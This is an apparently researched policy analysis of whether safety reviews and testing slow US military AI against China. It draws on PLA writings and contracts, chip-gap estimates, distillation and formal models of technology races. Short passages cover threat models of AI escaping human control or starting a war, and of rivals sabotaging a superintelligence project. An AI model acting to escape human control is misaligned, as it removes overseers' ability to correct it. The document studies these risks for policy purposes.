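Many of the writers did not trust the technology. Some wrote that commanders would reject advice no one could explain. Others warned that AI cannot tell soldiers from civilians, that an enemy could fool image recognition with doctored inputs, or that a system out of human control could start or widen a war. At least one called for restrictions on deploying military AI because people might not be able to control it. Some also raised a practical objection made in the American debate, that soldiers will not use a system they distrust.

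China also has little combat data for training AI. It has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military records exist only on paper.

The authors agreed that testing was essential but complained about how China did it. They said that testing was expensive, that standards were missing, and that it was impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. They asked for standard datasets and dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment. Some wanted developers to test every component separately before connecting it to others, which for a swarm means testing each drone alone and then in the group.

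These complaints partly confirm the premise of the speed argument. If China lacked testing standards, its developers probably had fewer formal requirements to meet than American ones did. But the Chinese writers saw this lack as a disadvantage. They argued that without common standards, systems from different makers would not work together and the PLA could not tell which ones were fit for combat.

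Bresnick's method probably makes Chinese experts look more worried than they are. He searched for articles that paired AI with words such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", and such articles are likely to discuss escalation. He then concentrated on those that mentioned obstacles. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because criticizing the PLA openly can damage a career. That is a sensible way to read cautious authors, but it would make many American journals look pessimistic too. Censorship may have had the opposite effect by removing the harshest articles.

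The sample also ends in 2022, before the current generation of language models, and Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence PLA decisions. An American under secretary can stop a weapon by withholding approval under Directive 3000.09, at least until someone obtains a waiver, but a worried engineer cannot stop one by publishing an article.

### The Party's need for control

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, which has its own reasons to be careful with AI. Generative models need large amounts of data, and Party rules put some information off limits, according to *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. It is unclear how far those rules apply to models the PLA builds for itself.

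Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that centralized command may also waste the speed that AI provides. If software proposes a target in ten seconds but a major must wait an hour for a general to approve the strike, the PLA gains very little from the software. In the American debate, that delay would count as a disadvantage of human control, though the Party would be imposing it for political reasons.

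But a lack of trust in officers can lead to more automation. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, CSET, 2026) argues that the PLA wants software to support decisions partly because it doubts its officers' judgment. Leaders who think that way might let a machine choose targets sooner than American leaders would, and might forbid junior officers to overrule it. So the Party's wish for control does not reliably produce caution about AI.

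### What the PLA asks for and buys

Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large share of them by hand, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. PLA units wanted software to find submarines in sonar data, track satellites and judge bomb damage from drone pictures. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

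Many of the requests gave the contractor only three to six months to finish the work. The researchers think the PLA experiments quickly, and they advise the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing. The deadlines are good evidence that the PLA buys quickly, but they do not show that it skips safety tests. Most of the budgets were small, and none of the requests was for a major weapon. An American unit could order a similar prototype on the same schedule without senior review, and Hegseth's "pace-setting projects" had deadlines just as short.

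Bureaucratic rules also limit China's military purchasing. Many requests exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, the kind of new firms the Pentagon tries to attract. The rule has exceptions, since some PLA units asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from the same two years and identifies 1,560 winners. Of the 338 that had won at least twice, almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of these companies had started after 2010. Still, state-owned firms and research institutes with defence ties took eleven of the top fifteen places.

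The 2,090 notices that gave a price added up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. That is a tiny part of Chinese military spending. But the PLA's purchases are growing, from 1,039 such awards published between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), an earlier CSET study, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020. It used different methods, so its count is not directly comparable with the later ones. CSET judged at the time that the PLA was spending roughly as much on AI as the American military.

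Public notices leave out classified contracts, which probably include the most advanced weapons, so the PLA may be further along than its notices suggest. The notices also do not show whether a product worked or any unit adopted it. Outsiders cannot easily check the 2026 study, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

### Language models and drone swarms in use

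There is much less evidence of what the PLA actually uses. The U.S. Department of Defense report says that AI and uncrewed systems increasingly appear in Chinese exercises and training, but the public text gives no count or failure rate. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fourteen public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to an article carried by Magzter. Its tasks included making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies, which would presumably help them cope with jamming. Such a contract shows that the PLA is working on the problem, but not that it has solved it.

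The PLA's clearest interest in language models is for propaganda. Chinese military researchers have complained that the PLA has too few people with the languages and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes the 2024 edition of the Pentagon's report as suggesting that generative AI could make up for the shortage. PLA requests in the CSET collection include one for a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes, and another for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

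These requests are the best support for Trump's complaint that competitors disregard civil liberties. They have little bearing on weapons testing, because a government that ruthlessly deceives civilians can still insist that its missiles hit their intended targets.

### Is China less restricted?

People who think China is constrained can cite the PLA's lack of combat data, its unfinished doctrine, its poor testing standards and the Party's fear of losing control. If they are right, the PLA shares many of the Pentagon's problems with trustworthy AI and has several of its own, and American officials who think China is racing ahead without hesitation are mistaken.

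One could argue that China is not constrained, because nearly all of these are difficulties rather than rules. No known Chinese policy requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. No independent legislature asks for a list of waivers, and no Chinese AI company is known to have refused the PLA a use of its models. The lack of known refusals is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company with objections could choose not to bid, and the award notices would not show this.

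The second reading is probably right about formal rules, but the speed argument holds only if the missing rules also save China useful time. The Chinese researchers think weak testing makes AI weapons harder to trust and less effective in battle. If they are right, a swarm that reaches the PLA early may go unused or fail in battle.

The speed argument could still hold if the PLA accepts a high failure rate, fields large numbers of mediocre drones and improves them during the war. China can afford to buy in quantity. It now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does, according to a Washington consultancy cited in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Against a nearby island, numbers might matter more than reliability. No public Chinese document shows whether the PLA has chosen this approach, and the PLA does not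 publish the records of field tests and accidents that would help to answer the question.

### Chips and computing power

The balance in military AI also depends on computing power, where the United States has a large lead that did not come from skipping tests. Developers need huge numbers of specialized chips to train a frontier model, and more to run it for many users. American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips and to the equipment for making them.

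In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images and public records to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, built it in Inner Mongolia. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

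Estimates of chip production, which cover more than two buildings, give a similar picture. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by their performance and concludes that Nvidia, the leading American designer, will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same ratio, putting Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia in 2026. One cause of the gap is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2028, but over the same period expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold.

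Production figures understate what China can use because they leave out foreign chips. The Pentagon's 2025 report said that smugglers had probably supplied DeepSeek and Huawei with American semiconductors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

Legal exports could matter more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. One trade decision could therefore bring China's computing power forward by two years or more, while a safety review delays one American system by months. Officials worried about losing the lead in AI should probably look at export licences first.

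Computing power matters less for some military uses of AI than for others. A drone can recognize a tank with a small program on a cheap chip, so a shortage of data centers would hardly delay a Chinese drone swarm. It would do more to limit AI that plans campaigns or searches millions of documents. China's leaders may also care less about having the best model. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. He said they want to develop everything from chips to applications and put AI to practical use.

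### How many months behind?

Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models changed during 2026. In June, *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) warned that the gap was closing. It cited a Stanford report on Arena, a ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers, in which the American lead had fallen from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put the earlier gap at three to six months and attributed the change to new American efforts to stop China from smuggling chips, renting them in nearby countries and copying American models.

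These figures measure different things. A model can lead narrowly in a popularity ranking but by much more on difficult tasks, and the nine-month figure is partly a forecast. A rough range of three to nine months is still useful for estimating how long the Pentagon has to put a new model to work. If the lead is nine months and the Pentagon installs each new American model after one month, its staff use a model eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If installation takes nine months, they have no advantage, even though American companies still lead commercially.

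This supports the speed argument, at least for general-purpose models, but it is a stronger case for quick installation than for skipping tests. A month of testing uses up a ninth of a nine-month lead or a third of a three-month one, and that delay may be justified for a model that ranks targets. The calculation also holds only if the PLA installs new Chinese models on the day they come out, and nobody outside China knows how long installation takes. Probasco and colleagues argue more broadly that leading in models does not guarantee leading in their military use.

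### Distillation

Chinese developers have stayed close to the American frontier partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, records its answers along with any visible reasoning, and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar answers. Because the student learns from worked solutions, it needs far less raw data and computing power than the teacher did. The developer needs only the teacher's answers, so it doesn't have to steal the teacher's code.

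Elbaum cites a 2023 case in which Stanford researchers spent about $600 to produce a model that followed instructions well, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford group started from a copy of Llama, whose training Meta had already paid for. Distillation made only the last stage of training cheap. Distillation also involves a delay, because a developer cannot copy a model's answers before the model exists.

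Chinese researchers have reportedly used the technique in military research, training AI systems for defence with models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Baptista 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). If so, some of the PLA's progress depends on American companies releasing their best models to the public, and faster public release would help China as well as the Pentagon.

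Elbaum therefore proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff inside the AI companies and get exclusive access to breakthrough models for a period before their public release. Although he wants the armed forces to move fast, his plan relies on delaying the models' release to the public. Unlike Hegseth's 30-day deadline, this delay could also give the Pentagon time to test a model before China can start copying it.

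## Formal models of a race in which each side chooses how much safety to buy

Mathematical models of technology races can make an argument's assumptions explicit, so that a reader can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds. They don't measure how much capability a country gives up for safety, because the people who build them choose the numbers. The American memos and the Chinese contracts don't measure it either.

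### Racing to the precipice

Many later models build on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for a race to build the first transformative AI but thought it could apply to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, c, that it cannot change. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally. A winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

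A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. An American official with e = 1 would see no difference between a safe Chinese victory and a catastrophe.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken. The limit depends on what the laggard would gain by overtaking:

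1. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to win. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ.
2. If the laggard accepts defeat, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
3. The laggard accepts defeat as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give this result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives it, as a special case of a more general model, and adds that the laggard chooses (1 − e) times the leader's safety. When the lead is smaller than e, these choices make the two scores equal, so the leader, who wins ties, would lose the race if it chose any more safety.

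Some examples show how much the result varies:

- With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.
- With a lead of 0.6 and the same enmity, it chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.
- With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

In the last example, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. If both agreed to take full precautions, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the laggard could break the agreement, cut its safety to just under 0.8, and win with a payoff of almost 0.8. This result can support both sides of the American debate. Mutual restraint would benefit both countries, as the norm-setting argument holds, but a leader that takes full precautions on its own gives its rival an incentive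 to cut safety and overtake it.

### The speed cost of safety

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. The extension below, which is not in their paper, lets the size of this reduction vary, because the speed argument and the norm-setting argument differ on it.

Let a team's score be c − ks, where k is the capability lost for each added unit of safety. Setting k = 1 gives the original model. When k is small, a laggard gains little by dropping precautions. To draw level, it has to cut its safety to Δ/k below the leader's. The same three steps then give s = Δ/(ke), again up to a maximum of 1.

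In the most dangerous of the examples, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. If k falls from 1 to 0.25, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to 20 percent. If k is 0.2 or less, the leader can take full precautions and still win. The rival is just as capable and hostile in every case. Two officials who agree completely about China can therefore disagree about testing if one thinks k is near 1 and the other thinks it is near 0.2.

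The formula also implies that lowering k, lengthening the lead and reducing enmity can substitute for one another. Halving k has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead. The test hubs in the negotiated defense bill might lower k, and export controls on chips might lengthen the lead. An official who fears that tests are eroding the United States' advantage therefore has options besides dropping them.

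Many writers on AI races assume that k is positive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) without regard for safety is "faster and easier". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a positive k as a condition instead. In its model, each country values its capability relative to its rival's, and both push alignment down to the lowest viable level, but only if alignment work slows the growth of capability.

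If k is negative, safety raises performance, so the dilemma disappears and both sides choose full safety even at maximum enmity. Jake Sullivan's comparison with railways and the Chinese engineers' complaint that poor standards make weapons less effective both amount to claims that k is negative. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, similarly treats risk management as a core part of competitive strategy.

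Each additional step in safety probably slows a programme more than the one before, as it did over the imaginary drone swarm's seven months of tests. Suppose the first 0.6 of safety doesn't reduce performance and the rest reduces it as much as in the original model. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity would then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.2. An official deciding whether to run another test needs to know how much that test would slow the programme, because an average over the whole programme could be badly misleading.

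Slowing work on frontier models may also set a laboratory back less than it seems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power devoted to making models more capable, from 50 to 25 percent. The laboratory reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in 22.1 months instead of 18, which is less than 25 percent longer. The delay is modest because the laboratory keeps adding chips and so has more computing power for the later stages of the work. The figures depend on Gan's assumption that computing power doubles every six months.

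### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. Teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions sharply.

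Research involves luck, so a small lead does not guarantee victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore added a measure they call decisiveness, or how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety gains little, so states mostly don't do it. Openness about capabilities is then safer than secrecy, and secrecy is safer only when decisiveness is high. They warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can raise the danger if it persuades governments that a small lead will win the race.

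Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

In the version of the model with private information, a state that thinks it is weak takes fewer precautions, so two states that each think they are behind could both take too few. The present competition partly fits this description, since experts in both the United States and China worry that their own country is behind or soon will be.

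### Laggards with a chance

In the original model, a longer lead never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found an exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed* by modeling the race over time. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better.

A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be somewhat cautious. The race is dangerous when the laggard is very hostile and its technology is just good enough to win. The laggard then gambles on a system it doesn't fully understand, and the leader may rush to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Under those conditions, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader.

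This complicates the case for using export controls to gain time for testing. A chip shortage would hold back China's frontier models much more than its drone swarms. In swarms, China might then be the capable but frustrated laggard that Stafford and colleagues worry about.

A little experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' positions in the race helped explain when they chose unsafe development. The researchers found this pattern in exploratory analysis and had not preregistered it as a prediction. The race was also short and simplified.

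### When safer weapons lead to more risk

Making a technology safer may lead states to take more risks with it, just as better brakes may lead drivers to go faster. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states hold back their most powerful technology if each use carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If researchers cut that chance to 16 percent, both states deploy the technology at every stage of the race, and a disaster becomes more likely overall.

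This complicates the norm-setting argument, in which soldiers' trust is a benefit of testing. A commander who would have left an untested swarm in storage may launch one that has passed its tests, and it will still attack some fuel trucks by mistake. The Army gains a useful weapon, but the total number of mistakes may rise because commanders use swarms more often.

A safety improvement is more likely to reduce the danger between very hostile states, because they would deploy their most powerful weapons anyway. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, in which competition can also cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough. But Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would make the world more dangerous than before.

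### How well the models fit military AI

Most of these models assume that a disaster would harm both sides, which fits an AI system that escapes human control much better than it fits a faulty weapon. If an American drone swarm mistakes fuel trucks for launchers, China suffers no harm and may gain.

The original model's result changes considerably if one side's failure counts as a victory for the other (again an extension that is not in the paper). With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the laggard gets 1 − s by waiting for the leader to fail and just under s − 0.2 by overtaking. The two are equal at s = 0.6, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.2. A laggard that can gain from its rival's failure has less reason to gamble, so the leader can be more careful. For ordinary weapons, the original model therefore probably exaggerates how far competition lowers safety. Competition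 could still be harmful, since Stafford and colleagues found that their main results held when a disaster hurt only the state that caused it.

These models also assume that the race has a finishing line, but the Pentagon and the PLA will go on fielding and replacing systems for decades. An early advantage may last only until the other side's next system. The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that real policy comes out of struggles within each country, and that a president facing an election may act against the country's long-term interest.

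The biggest gap is in the data. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that teams which ignore safety develop AI faster, and gives a lack of data as its reason for using a model. A model can show what would follow if k were 0.25, but records of real programmes are needed to find out whether k has that value.

### Whether two rivals could pause together

Roussel and colleagues studied the most drastic restriction, a halt to developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every economically important field. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a halt. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and the winner of a race has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they took from surveys of AI researchers.

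In their model, whether two states pause can depend on whether each trusts the other to pause. In a winner-takes-all race between equally capable states with little technological uncertainty, a state does better to pause alongside its rival if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If its rival races, the catastrophe has to be about 8.9 times as bad for pausing to be the better choice. Between those figures, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.

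Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examined how long such a pause could last between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader, as Chinese companies do through distillation. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, which leaves more time for a pause than the lead suggests. Another of Gan's findings, however, is a serious point in favour of the speed argument. Some domestic rules that made the leader's own development safer raised the danger for the world, because they slowed the leader late in the process and let the follower catch up at a dangerous stage.

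An agreement would also get harder to keep over time. Both countries go on building data centers during the pause, so with each passing month a cheater could advance faster and the other country would have less time to respond. In Gan's example the agreement holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

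In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if their rivals stop, but if they cannot observe one another properly, each holds out in the hope that the others will stop first. When the danger seems small, companies may not slow down at all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two evenly matched firms cannot sustain a safe pace permanently if the hazard is low.

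### The security dilemma

A country that arms itself only for defence can still frighten its neighbour. The neighbour cannot be sure of the country's intentions, so it arms too, and both end up less secure. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. The race model leaves out this effect because it treats enmity as fixed. But racing can increase enmity, which then makes both sides take fewer safety precautions.

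AI is especially prone to such misunderstandings because civilian and military work overlap. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Chinese military researchers connected its success with wider American capabilities. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly argues that a strategy one side considers "reasonable hedging" looks like aggression to the other.

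*Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that the United States should visibly limit itself for its own benefit, but making limits visible is difficult. Chinese officials can read Directive 3000.09, but they cannot see whether the Pentagon tested a particular swarm properly, so a secret test may improve the weapon without reassuring them.

Supporters of the speed argument would instead resolve the dilemma by making a country so strong that nobody dares to attack it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this view to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who held that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace because the weaker side would be foolish to fight. The paper rejects the idea that racing without safety measures makes a country more secure. The race model partly supports both positions, since a long lead allows more safety, but a race that increases enmity reduces that benefit.

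### Deterring a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would stop any great power from winning such a race. Its reasoning is that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they will disable the project before it succeeds. If every government expects this, none will try for a monopoly. The paper calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

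In the race model, a longer lead improves safety because the leader can take more precautions without falling behind, whereas under MAIM a longer lead is dangerous because it gives the rival a reason to attack.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer deterrence through the threat of sabotage to racing, but they warn that sabotage could escalate into war and would probably slow progress only for a while. They add that if countries protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

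Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that rivals would see a superintelligence project as a reason for military intervention, but differ in concluding that informed governments should prefer mutual restraint. They argue that if the technology would give its owner a decisive advantage, racing for it risks both a great-power war and a loss of control. In their view, the obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust. The argument is weakest in assuming that governments are informed, because leaders who think the danger of losing control is small would still choose to race.

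In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States depend less on the outcome of the race. They want it to become more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes.

Their approach is easier to apply to weapons than MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage. A rival can find and threaten the few enormous data centers that a frontier model depends on. A drone swarm doesn't depend on such sites, and thousands of drones may be in storage by the time a rival learns of them, so a threat of sabotage would do little to stop either country from fielding a swarm.

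## How long safety reviews, testing and pauses have taken

No public dataset compares AI programmes that faced safety restrictions with similar ones that did not, so nobody has directly measured how much these restrictions slow development. Auditors, Pentagon officials and AI companies have published partial evidence, such as how many weapons went through senior review, why programmes ran late, and how long companies paused model training.

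### Use of senior review

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Directive 3000.09 had not required any weapon to undergo senior review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a Congressional Research Service report from 2019 that also identified none. The directive was more than six years old by then, so senior review, the approval step that looks slowest on paper, had not directly delayed any weapon.

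Breaking Defense offered two explanations. Either no proposed weapon had the combination of autonomy and lethality that triggers a review, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that did. The first seems more likely, because even in 2023 the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experiments, which the directive does not regulate. If so, hardly any weapons had reached the review, and the 2019 statement doesn't show how long a review takes. Reviews could start to cause delays as these programmes move into formal development.

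Officials have disclosed less since the 2023 revision. In August of that year a senior Pentagon specialist in autonomy said that the department had started the process but that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The remark could mean that officials were reviewing a particular weapon, or only that they had begun following the new procedures. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that in November the Pentagon would not say whether it was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Congress may know more, because the Pentagon is required to send it annual reports.

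A review requirement can also slow programmes that never go through review. Engineers may add a human operator to avoid the review, or drop an idea because they expect officials to reject it. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that under the 2012 version it was unclear whom to ask or how to begin a review. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to answer such questions. Nobody has counted the weapons that designers changed or abandoned for this reason, so neither side of the debate over speed can show how large the effect is.

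The revision probably also reduced the number of weapons that need review. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher at George Mason University, pointed to the new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous gun to protect itself. If it came near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, as long as it targeted only equipment.

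### Delays from tests and delays from faults

There is better evidence on testing, though most of it is more than ten years old. In 2011 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, commissioned a review of 40 major programmes with significant delays. According to ExecutiveGov, testing itself had delayed only seven of them and was never the main cause. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reported that problems found in testing delayed 37 of the 40, and that these delays were much longer than any caused by the testing itself. The resulting memo is somewhat more credible because Carter, whose job was to get weapons bought, signed it together with the Pentagon's chief tester.

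The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E, 2014) later studied a larger group of 115 delayed programmes. Trouble with running a test, such as an unavailable range, contributed to the delay in 26 of them, or 23 percent, but DOT&E found that it was never the only reason. The most common reason was a fault that testers had discovered in the weapon's performance.

These studies separate the time spent on a test from the time spent fixing the faults it reveals. Suppose a month of trials shows that the imaginary drone swarm mistakes fuel trucks for launchers, and retraining takes three weeks. DOT&E would attribute the three weeks to a fault in the swarm. A supporter of the speed argument could reply that without the trials the Army would have had its drones about seven weeks earlier. That is true, but those drones would still have mistaken fuel trucks for launchers. The month of trials is a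 delay caused by safety testing, but the three weeks of retraining count as one only if the fault would not have mattered in war, or if engineers could have fixed it just as well after fielding.

The figures also omit any unnecessary time scheduled for testing, because a programme counts as late only when it misses its schedule. If planners allow a year for tests that need only four months, the programme can finish on time and still lose eight months.

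DOT&E has an interest in the result, but an outside audit reached a similar one. *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, mainly found that DOT&E's oversight had led to few significant disputes and only limited increases in cost and time. *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, by POGO, a group that campaigns for strict testing, reports that 90 percent of the programmes DOT&E evaluated had no significant dispute with it.

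Operational tests are also cheap for most programmes. DOT&E (2011) reviewed 76 programmes and found that the tests added an average of 0.65 percent to the cost. The percentage was highest for programmes with small budgets, especially where testers had to use up expensive equipment. Cheap attack drones could easily fall into this group, since each live trial may destroy one, so the average probably understates the relative cost of testing a swarm.

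According to *Test subject*, military leaders complain that the test office is too averse to risk, gets involved too late and takes too long to report. The last two complaints are about timing, which the Pentagon could improve without testing less. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the methods of leading companies, which test repeatedly while they are still developing a product. It made 13 recommendations, which would lower k in the race model.

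### Other causes of delay in drone programmes

GAO's recent audits of drone programmes are mostly about organisation and money. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) examined how the Navy is adopting uncrewed ships, submarines and aircraft, and found that it needs to address problems of leadership and organisation. The Navy develops these systems separately for each domain, such as the air or the sea surface. A new drone therefore has to compete for funds with weapons that are already a priority in its domain, as Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* explained. Dropping a safety test would not help a drone programme that is losing funds to those weapons.

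Technical failure is another common cause of delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some of the Pentagon's costliest weapons programmes were still postponing their milestones. GAO recommends requiring mature technologies, because a programme that starts with an unproven component may have to wait years for it to work. This requirement is a restriction, but it is meant to deliver weapons faster.

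Approvals slow some programmes. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, November 2026) described the process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons as historically lengthy. Directive 3000.09 is probably not the main reason, because most weapons that defend bases against drones are exempt from its senior review.

Officials do not appear to have published comparable figures on how long AI programmes wait for security authorization, data access or parts from suppliers. Hegseth's January memo lists the first two among its "blockers". The Barrier Removal Board would be well placed to record these waits, since programme managers ask it for waivers.

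### Replicator

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative in August 2023. The Pentagon planned to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The first systems it chose included the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles and then dives on its target, and an uncrewed submarine.

The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of Replicator drones by the deadline, according to one former defense official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). WTMA's *Trump pushes massive drone surge despite Replicator issues* (2025) incorrectly presents the number as the research service's own finding. Two months before the deadline, Hegseth had told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards fielding multiple thousands, Responsible Statecraft reported.

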